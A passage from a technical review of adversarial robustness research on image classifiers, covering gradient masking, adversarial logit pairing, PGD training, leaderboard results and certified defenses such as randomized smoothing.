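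| Change to the pixel | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.79 |

At the original image, a small bump in the loss makes it rise slightly to the left, so FGSM moves the pixel in the wrong direction, all the way to −0.10. The loss there is 0.05, lower than before the attack, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. At +0.10 the loss is 2.79, which means that the network gives the right answer a probability of only 6%.

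The measurements fit this explanation. On 1,000 ImageNet test images, the single-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3 reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On the network trained by Kurakin and colleagues, it reached 7%. Tramèr and colleagues also compared the directions chosen by the two attacks, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The measure was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one. The trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's, but it pointed in a direction of little use to an attacker. With distillation, by contrast, the gradient had vanished.

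The error rates below are for a budget of 16 levels. Both networks get 22.0% of unaltered images wrong.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient step, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |

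The direct attack is much stronger than the transferred one against the ordinary network, as expected. The order reverses for the adversarially trained network, where the direct attack raises the error rate by fewer than 5 percentage points over the rate on unaltered images, while the transferred attack raises it by more than 14.

The last row comes from an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to get past the bump. It uses half the budget on a random change and the other half on a gradient step from there. In the one-pixel example, a random move to +0.05 puts the attacker on the steep slope, and the gradient step then reaches +0.10. A move to −0.05 would fail, but an image has many pixels and an attacker can try again. The attack computes only one gradient, yet it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also beat an attack with two gradient steps, so the network's gradient at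 the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training had made the single-step attack itself produce weaker examples. If the network had simply overfit by learning to recognise single-step examples, those examples would have remained effective against other models. But on an undefended Inception v4, examples made on the adversarially trained network caused only 31.1% error, compared with 39.2% for those made on an ordinary Inception v3.

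Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not intend. The designers wanted a low loss on every allowed change to an input, but the formal objective was only a low loss on the changes that the single-step attack produced. Because the attack's strength depends on the network's own weights, training could meet that objective by weakening the attack instead of making the network robust.

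Adding a random start to the attack used in training is not enough to fix this. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network against their new single-step attack, which has a random start, until it classified over 90% of the resulting examples correctly. Its accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack was 18.0%. Single-step training can therefore fail even on small images, where researchers usually have enough compute to train with PGD. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe label leaking and gradient masking from single-step training on ImageNet at the 16-level budget, and uses a two-step attack instead.

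### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training. They computed some of the training examples on other, previously trained networks, which they kept fixed. The network being trained can't make those examples weaker, so it has to learn to classify them.

This reduced the masking. In the two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the best loss found, up from 7%. It also helped against black-box attacks. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the worst of 20 transferred attacks caused 27.0% error, compared with 34.5% after single-step training alone. Error on unaltered images was 20.2%.

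Tramèr and colleagues did not claim that their defense stopped iterative white-box attacks, and Kannan and colleagues later measured only 1.3% accuracy against them. Kannan and colleagues also found a lower black-box accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had made their transferred examples on ordinary networks, and the best Inception v3 had kept 66.6% accuracy. Kannan and colleagues made examples on a network trained against a multi-step attack, and these cut accuracy to 47.1%. A black-box score is therefore also only an upper bound on robustness, and it depends on which networks the evaluator used to make the attacks.

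### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues ran multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet and added a new penalty. Adversarial logit pairing asks the network to give an image and its attacked version similar logits as well as the same label. If $x_i$ is a training image, $x'_i$ its attacked version and $Z$ the list of logits, training minimises

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|Z(x_i) - Z(x'_i)\big\|_2^2,$$

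where $J$ is the usual loss on a mixture of original and attacked images, $m$ is the number of images in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope was that the network would learn to rely on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, and ignore whatever the attack had added.

The headline claim was that white-box accuracy on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9% at a budget of 16/255. The 1.5% belongs to the single-step network of Kurakin and colleagues. Multi-step adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9% in the same tests, so the penalty itself appeared to add 24 percentage points. It had added far less on two datasets of small images, about 3 points on MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN. Such a large gain on the hardest dataset is a reason to check how the method was tested. No attack on ImageNet had used more than ten steps, whereas the MNIST attack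 had used 40.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the randomly chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

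Plots of the loss around individual images showed why 10 or 20 steps had not been enough. The penalty sometimes lowered the loss close to the original image and made the loss surface bumpier, so gradient descent needed more steps to find an adversarial example than on an ordinary network. With enough steps, the attack reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected to how Kannan and colleagues generated their training examples. The training used targeted attacks, which push each image towards a chosen wrong class instead of simply raising the loss. Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted attacks for evaluating ImageNet defenses, but training only on them prepares a model for a weaker attacker than one who may cause any error.

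### The reply, and what followed

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow accepted the result for the released network but said the numbers in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were now investigating. This limits what the 0.6% can show about the published 27.9%, which was for an Inception v3 network. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a model that, according to their code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, classified ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point to a second difference. The attacked network learned its labels from unaltered images only and used attacked images only in the penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended learning labels from both.

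The re-evaluation showed that the test behind the 27.9% figure was too weak to support it, since a network of this kind can look robust after ten attack steps when it isn't. It did not directly refute the figure. The original models were unavailable, so nobody else could run the longer attack on them.

In December 2018, Xie and colleagues still presented 27.9% as the previous best result on ImageNet, while noting that the claimed robustness was "subject to controversy". Their own adversarial training, without logit pairing, did far better in the same ten-step test. This suggests that Kannan and colleagues' 3.9% baseline was weak, which made the gain from pairing look larger. In 2019, Summers and Dinneen accepted that logit pairing was not robust on ImageNet, but argued that nobody had refuted its gains on smaller datasets.

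### Logit pairing on small and larger images

Mosbach and colleagues had already run tests on the smaller datasets, including tests of two other methods from the original paper that need less computation and no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to random pairs of unaltered images, which usually show different things. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. It is not obvious why treating unrelated images alike should make a network robust, and Kannan and colleagues had been surprised by how well it worked on MNIST.

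In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy under PGD with default settings and a single starting point. The second is accuracy after a search for stronger attack settings, with larger steps, more steps and many random restarts (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets). Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets.

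| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, labels from unaltered images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, half the images attacked | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
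| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images attacked | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

The two low-compute methods failed on every dataset, including MNIST, so a better test on the smallest dataset would have been enough to reject them. That test would have needed many restarts. A single run of 200 larger steps still left the squeezed MNIST network at 39.0% accuracy, and restarts caused the rest of the drop. For some images, only a few of 10,000 starting points led the attack to a high loss. A gradient-free attack, which estimates the slope by trying many nearby random changes, did worse than PGD and left accuracy at 54.1%. Researchers often use such attacks to check for gradient masking, but they can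 also get stuck on a bumpy loss surface.

Adversarial logit pairing with labels from unaltered images is the best example here of a method that worked on small images and then failed on larger ones. Under the strongest attack, it matched adversarial training on MNIST and had the highest accuracy of any method on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy was only 0.8%, compared with 16.3% for adversarial training on attacked images. Image size may not be the only reason, because the Tiny ImageNet models were trained against a targeted attack. Mosbach and colleagues found that training against an untargeted attack made models more robust on that dataset, as Engstrom and colleagues had expected.

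They also attacked a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released, and reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%.

Pairing seems to help a little when half the training images are attacked, by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Tiny ImageNet. When all of them are attacked, the benefit disappears. Mosbach and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two could be chance. They also say the remaining gain might come from a distorted loss surface that their strongest attack could not fully overcome.

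### Shrinking the logits instead of pairing them

A network can reduce the pairing penalty without becoming robust. Suppose its logit for the right class is 10 on the original image and 4 on the attacked one. The squared difference is 36. If the network divides all its logits by 10, the squared difference falls to 0.36. This cuts the penalty by 99% without changing any prediction.

Summers and Dinneen show that training always pushes in this direction. Write the logits as a common scale $\gamma$ times $\ell$ for the original image and $\tilde\ell$ for the attacked one. For each class, half the squared difference has the derivative

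$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \gamma}\,\tfrac12\big(\gamma\ell - \gamma\tilde\ell\big)^2 = \gamma\,(\ell-\tilde\ell)^2,$$

which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is positive and the logits differ. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the scale. The ordinary classification loss resists, since it rewards a large gap between the right class and the others, and the two settle on a compromise.

On CIFAR-10, adding the pairing penalty to adversarial training cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Penalising large logits directly, without pairing, gave slightly more than half of pairing's improvement against a ten-step PGD attack. Adding the direct penalty to a network that already used pairing only made results worse. Much of the apparent benefit of matching each image with its attacked version therefore came from keeping the logits small.

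Summers and Dinneen found this encouraging, because small logits are easy to obtain. They tried label smoothing, which trains the network towards less confident answers, and got over 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the ten-step attack without training on adversarial examples. But the results of Mosbach and colleagues for logit squeezing are a reason to distrust that figure. Summers and Dinneen also reported a reason for doubt themselves, since smoothing the labels by just 1% raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD improved much more gradually. They couldn't explain the difference, but we would expect it if smoothing mainly disrupts the gradient at the original image.

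### Two defenses from CVPR 2018

A defense can also fail on ImageNet because its designers never attacked the whole system. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined the two white-box defenses at that year's CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Both defenses clean up the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and both papers reported ImageNet results. Athalye and Carlini reduced both defenses to 0% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 4/255, smaller than the original papers had allowed.

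Pixel Deflection, by Prakash and colleagues, replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The replacement step has no useful gradient, so Athalye and Carlini used BPDA, the substitute-gradient method from the ICLR study. They made the classifier give a wrong label of their choosing for 97% of images, counting a success only if that label appeared in at least nine of ten random runs.

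The other defense, the high-level representation guided denoiser by Liao and colleagues, uses a neural network to remove the attacker's changes. It has no randomness and no step that blocks gradients. Unmodified PGD, run through the denoiser and the classifier together, produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

Liao and colleagues had tested against a zero-knowledge attacker, who doesn't know about the denoiser. They acknowledged this in their paper, calling such attacks "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini point out that Carlini and Wagner had defined that attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against a very weak opponent. Many published defenses already passed this test, and any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. Even a black-box attacker may know that a defense exists, and lacks only its exact parameters.

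The denoiser had won the NIPS 2017 defense contest, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the submitted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues note that its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some of those attacks, while another entry, built on their ensemble-trained network, had an accuracy of at least 53.6% against every attack. Xie and colleagues later tested the denoiser more strictly. They allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels and counted an image as correct only if the denoiser classified it correctly under all five of the contest's best attacks. Its accuracy on this test was 0.04%, even though none of the attacks had access to its weights.

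## Which defenses held up, and how far did they scale?

PGD adversarial training held up well. Later attacks lowered its claimed accuracy by about one percentage point on MNIST and two or three points on CIFAR-10, and nearly all of today's top-ranked defenses derive from it. The claims made for certified defenses also held up, since no attack can break a valid proof, but for years nobody could apply these defenses to networks large enough for ImageNet.

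### Training against a strong attack

Mądry and colleagues tested PGD unusually carefully before relying on it for training. They restarted it many times on the same image and measured how far apart the resulting adversarial examples were. The distances were about what one would expect between random points, so PGD was finding many different adversarial examples, all with about the same loss. If any starting point leads to roughly the same loss, one new random start per image on each pass through the data is enough, which keeps the computation needed for training manageable.

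They also gave a reason why updating the weights on attacked images should lower the worst-case loss. Let $\delta^*$ be the allowed change that raises the loss on image $x$ the most. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, says that

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

Adjusting the weights also shifts the worst change $\delta^*$, but the loss is already at its maximum there, so a small shift barely affects it and the trainer can treat $\delta^*$ as fixed. The theorem that justifies this assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on their observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training. If the attack stops well short of the maximum, the gradient is computed at the wrong image, which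 is why single-step training failed.

Network size mattered more for adversarial training than for ordinary training. Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples ended up giving every image the same label, even though they could learn the digits from unaltered images. A robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary because it has to keep a whole box of altered images around each original on the correct side. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a standard network made ten times wider.

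| Attack | MNIST, maximum change 0.3 | CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one start (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps and 20 starts on MNIST, 20 steps on CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

These networks show neither of the first two warning signs of masked gradients, because iterative attacks do more damage than FGSM and direct attacks do more than transferred ones. Mądry and colleagues also released their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks in a public challenge.

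Three years later, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on both networks. Accuracy fell to 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10. They list the originally reported figures as 89.62% and 47.04%, slightly higher than those in the table. The conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD therefore held up well on these networks.

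On MNIST, the most effective attack was, oddly, Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes without using gradients. It left 88.56% accuracy, slightly less than the 90.57% left by the best white-box gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, the best gradient attack was more effective, leaving 44.28% accuracy compared with 53.10% for Square Attack. A plausible cause of the MNIST result is that the network learns to threshold pixels, as Schmidt and colleagues suspected many successful defenses on that dataset do.

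One of the original claims did fail. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network only against attacks that limit the maximum change per pixel, but they reported, based on tests with PGD, that it also kept "quite good accuracy" at a Euclidean distance of 4.5. In broader tests by Schott and colleagues, it kept only 35% accuracy at a distance of 1.5. Outside the threat model used in training, even the best-tested defense of the period was far weaker than it had first appeared.

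### Reaching ImageNet

Early attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet used attacks that were too weak, either in training or in testing. By the end of 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues had enough computing power to do adversarial training on ImageNet the way Mądry and colleagues had done it on small images.

The first results that held up under AutoAttack were modest. Engstrom and others released an adversarially trained ImageNet network in 2019 and reported 33.4% accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein lowered this to 27.6% with AutoAttack on 1,000 validation images. These tests allowed perturbations of up to 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 used in the earlier work on single-step training and logit pairing, so part of the later success on ImageNet comes from an easier test.

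Qin and colleagues tried another approach in 2019, local linearization, which trains the network to keep its loss close to a straight line around each image. An attack then needs fewer steps to find the worst change, so training takes less computation. They tested their CIFAR-10 network with 200 attack steps from each of 180 starting points and reported 52.81% accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 52.84%. This was the only one of 49 networks without randomness on which AutoAttack failed to lower the reported figure, which suggests that later attacks find little more when the original test was thorough.

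### The current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. Amini and colleagues lead on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training to suppress small variations in its internal features. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the previous CIFAR-10 record.

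| Network | Dataset and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Engstrom and others, 2019 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% |
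| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The last 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 are slightly less trustworthy than the rest. Suppressing small variations resembles rounding, which can hide a gradient without removing the adversarial examples, and AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that wasn't designed for this step. It does include Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and so gives some protection against mistaking a hidden gradient for robustness. Even without those points, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017.

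Much of the rise on CIFAR-10 came with more training data, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues predicts. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now generate more. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million distinct synthetic images to train their best network. On the ImageNet leaderboard, 29 of the 30 models used no extra data, so the gains there must have come mainly from better architectures and training methods.

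Progress has since slowed, or at least the leaderboard has. Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest model was two years old.

### Is there a ceiling near 90%?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

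$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so the researchers could estimate the result of training on perfect synthetic data.

The formula was useful at the scales they could check. It implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for its amount of training data. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.6%, about one percentage point above the old record, which was set by a network with 267 million weights. A larger run then reached the 73.7% in the table.

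The formula levels off at about 90% accuracy when extrapolated much further. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute behind their best network, and nobody can check a fit that far out. The exact ceiling also depends on how losses are converted into accuracies. It is much safer to conclude that each further point of accuracy takes a lot of compute than that accuracy levels off at 90%.

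As a second line of evidence, three members of the research team tried to label the attacked images that had fooled the best network. AutoAttack had produced 2,629 of these from the 10,000 test images. If we assume the three would have labeled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, given the same task, would have reached 85.31%.

Some of the attacked images no longer showed the object named in their label. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four raters recognised the object. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had made a horse, for example, look like another animal. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy to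 96.5%.

The evidence that networks and people share the same limit is thin. All the human raters belonged to the team, and the attack targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness to attack. The published averages also imply that the raters mislabelled roughly one in eight of the same images before they were altered, which would account for a third or more of the human shortfall. The invalid images do show that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a small picture depicts, and when that happens a perfect score is not a sensible target.

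### What the surviving method costs

A robust network takes far more computation to train than an ordinary one and makes more mistakes on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the current leader in robustness gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, while the best ordinary classifier gets 0.5% wrong. On ImageNet, the figures are 21.2% and 9.0%.

Those comparisons mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. Bunzel therefore also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture, where published figures existed. The robust networks scored an average of 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. He took the ordinary networks' figures from papers and model collections instead of running all the networks under the same conditions, so those figures are only approximate.

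Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who argue that the trade-off is inherent, and work by Pang and colleagues, who think a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. Between 2017 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 networks gained about 30 points of robust accuracy and more than 6 points of ordinary accuracy, which suggests the trade-off isn't fixed. But better data and larger networks help ordinary classifiers too, so making a network robust may still lower its ordinary accuracy.

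Robustness to one kind of change also carries over poorly to others, as attacks that rotated digits or altered a few pixels showed on MNIST. A leaderboard score for attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255 doesn't measure robustness to either of these.

Commercial systems that answer questions about pictures also lack visual robustness. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary PGD to make transferred attacks and tried them on six of these systems. The attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time in tests of mistaken identity and content-filter evasion. The researchers call the problem "largely unsolved".

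### From small proofs to randomized smoothing

A certified defense's guarantee doesn't depend on how hard the evaluator attacked, but the early methods were difficult to scale. Exact methods determine whether any allowed change to the input can alter the prediction. By 2019, none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

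Other methods calculate conservative bounds rather than exact ones. Interval bound propagation, for example, replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates ranges for the values in each later layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest score in the right class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, no attack within those pixel ranges can succeed.

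The ranges are often much too wide. Suppose a pixel $x$ can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, and the network carries it along two separate paths and then computes $x - x$. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges gets −0.2 to 0.2, because it doesn't record that both values come from the same pixel. Over many layers the excess builds up until the ranges of all the classes overlap and the method can't certify anything, even when the network is robust. Training a network to keep the ranges narrow helps, but it also restricts the network.

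Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got round this by not analysing the network's layers at all. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the technique to certify an ImageNet classifier, with a looser guarantee. Take any classifier $f$ and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, to many copies of an image. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often. If the most common class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, then no change smaller than

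$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

in Euclidean distance can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the network labels 91,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". Allowing for sampling error with 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 0.907, and no other class can exceed 0.093. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.32 and −1.32, so

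$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}(1.32 + 1.32) = 0.66.$$

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these numbers. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The cloud loses "cat" votes fastest if the boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move, and in that case the probability of "cat" becomes $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which equals $R$ when $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The argument doesn't depend on the size or design of the network. The network only has to classify noisy images well, which it can learn through ordinary training on noisy images.

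| Euclidean distance on ImageNet | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy with a certificate | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(For a distance of 2.0, Cohen and colleagues give 19% and list a noise level of 0.5. By their own formula, 100,000 samples at that level can't certify more than about 1.9, so the figure probably belongs to a noisier network.)

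These percentages aren't directly comparable to the leaderboard's 62%, because the budgets are very different. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a Euclidean distance of 0.5 evenly over them, each changes by a third of one brightness level. Changing every value by 4 levels, as the ImageNet leaderboard allows, gives a distance of about 6.1, which is more than twelve times as large. The certificate also covers some changes outside the leaderboard's limit, such as a large change to one pixel. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work on certifying regions of other shapes, along with negative results for smoothing.

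Larger images are less of an obstacle for smoothing than for other certified methods. Averaging each 4×4 block of a noisy 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image with a quarter of the noise. Smoothing can therefore use four times as much noise on the larger image, which allows a radius four times as large. However, the same change per pixel covers four times the Euclidean distance in the larger image, so the protection per pixel should stay about the same.

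Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card, so Cohen and colleagues ran it on only 500 pictures, which gives the 49% figure a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Predicting a class without a certificate takes far fewer noisy copies of the picture. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of pictures. An attacker could make it decline more often by pushing two classes close to a tie.

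### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that users may overestimate what certificates guarantee. A certificate gives a distance within which the prediction won't change, even if it is wrong. Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a cat well beyond the certified distance, to a point where the network labels nearly all noisy copies "dog". The smoothed classifier will answer "dog" and issue a valid certificate for it. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 for every input. It can certify every answer, though most are wrong.

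They add that certificates can help an attacker by showing which region isn't worth searching, so they want only people with trusted access to the model to see the certificates. They also worry that a company may leave out other protections if it believes its model has a guarantee, even though the usual certificates don't cover changes such as rotation.

None of this undermines the figures Cohen and colleagues reported, because certified accuracy starts from unaltered test images and counts only those the classifier labels correctly. Cullen and colleagues also accept that the prediction will hold if an attacker stays within the certified distance. Their objection concerns systems in use, where nobody knows the right label or how far an attacker has already moved the image. In their view, operators can't tell from a certificate whether an input is clean, and the only reliable signal is a missing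 certificate.

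## Did later defenses avoid the same errors?

Later defenses mostly repeated the same errors, although researchers began to test them much more seriously. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses recently published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, and got past all of them. According to Carlini's *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack. Almost no papers did this in 2017, and about a third did in 2018.

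### Thirteen defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose each defense to illustrate a different idea, so the thirteen are not a random sample and can't give a failure rate for the field. But they reported on every defense they had selected, so they didn't leave out any that survived. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the new attack worked. (One group never replied.)

| Defense, tested on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Original result | After the new attack |
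|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (an ensemble of yes-or-no classifiers) | 0.031 | 57% accuracy | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (several networks trained to disagree) | 0.01 | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | 8/255 | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| The Odds are Odd (a detector) | 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

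Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but the defense added almost nothing, because the underlying network had already been trained to resist attacks and scored 42.5% without the blending. The defense's designers had tried to account for the random blending by averaging several finished adversarial examples, each from an attack that had already failed. Averaging the gradient at every step works much better because the attack can still change direction.

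Some errors were simpler. The main attacks used to test the ensemble diversity defense ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second kind of attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

### A network with a deliberately useless gradient

Most defenses that masked their gradients did so by accident, but k-winners-take-all was designed to. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs (the top tenth in the version attacked) and sets the rest to zero.

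Suppose a layer keeps only the larger of two outputs, 5.0 and 4.9, and sets the other to 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 5.1, the next layer receives 0 and 5.1 instead of 5.0 and 0. The gradient doesn't reflect this switch because it is calculated as if the first output stays larger. Along a random direction from a real image, the loss stayed almost flat, jumped, and went flat again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input.

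The designers knew that gradient attacks would work poorly here, so they also transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network. They called this the strongest black-box attack, but it is often weak because two networks of the same design can differ a lot internally if they start from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so this test was unlikely to refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

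They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the designers had used. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then looked at the loss around individual images, saw that it jumped abruptly, and measured the slope over a wider region instead. At each step, their new attack tried 20,000 random changes to the image, each about as large as the budget, and used the results to estimate an average slope, in which the jumps largely cancel. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version of the defense and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

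Adversarial training alone would have given far higher accuracy under attack than 0.16%. The defense had weakened the attacks used in both training and testing, as thermometer encoding had at ICLR 2018.

### Adding noise to catch an attack

The Odds are Odd, by Roth and colleagues, is a harder case, because its published results contained no obvious warning sign. The detector adds random noise to an image and measures how far the predicted class's lead over each other class falls. If $y$ is the predicted class, $i$ another class and $Z$ the list of logits, the drop is

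$$D_i(x) = \big(Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[Z(x+\delta)_y - Z(x+\delta)_i\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the noise. The detector rejects the image if the drop is unusually large for any class. Adversarial examples from standard attacks do have large drops, for reasons that a few invented numbers make clear:

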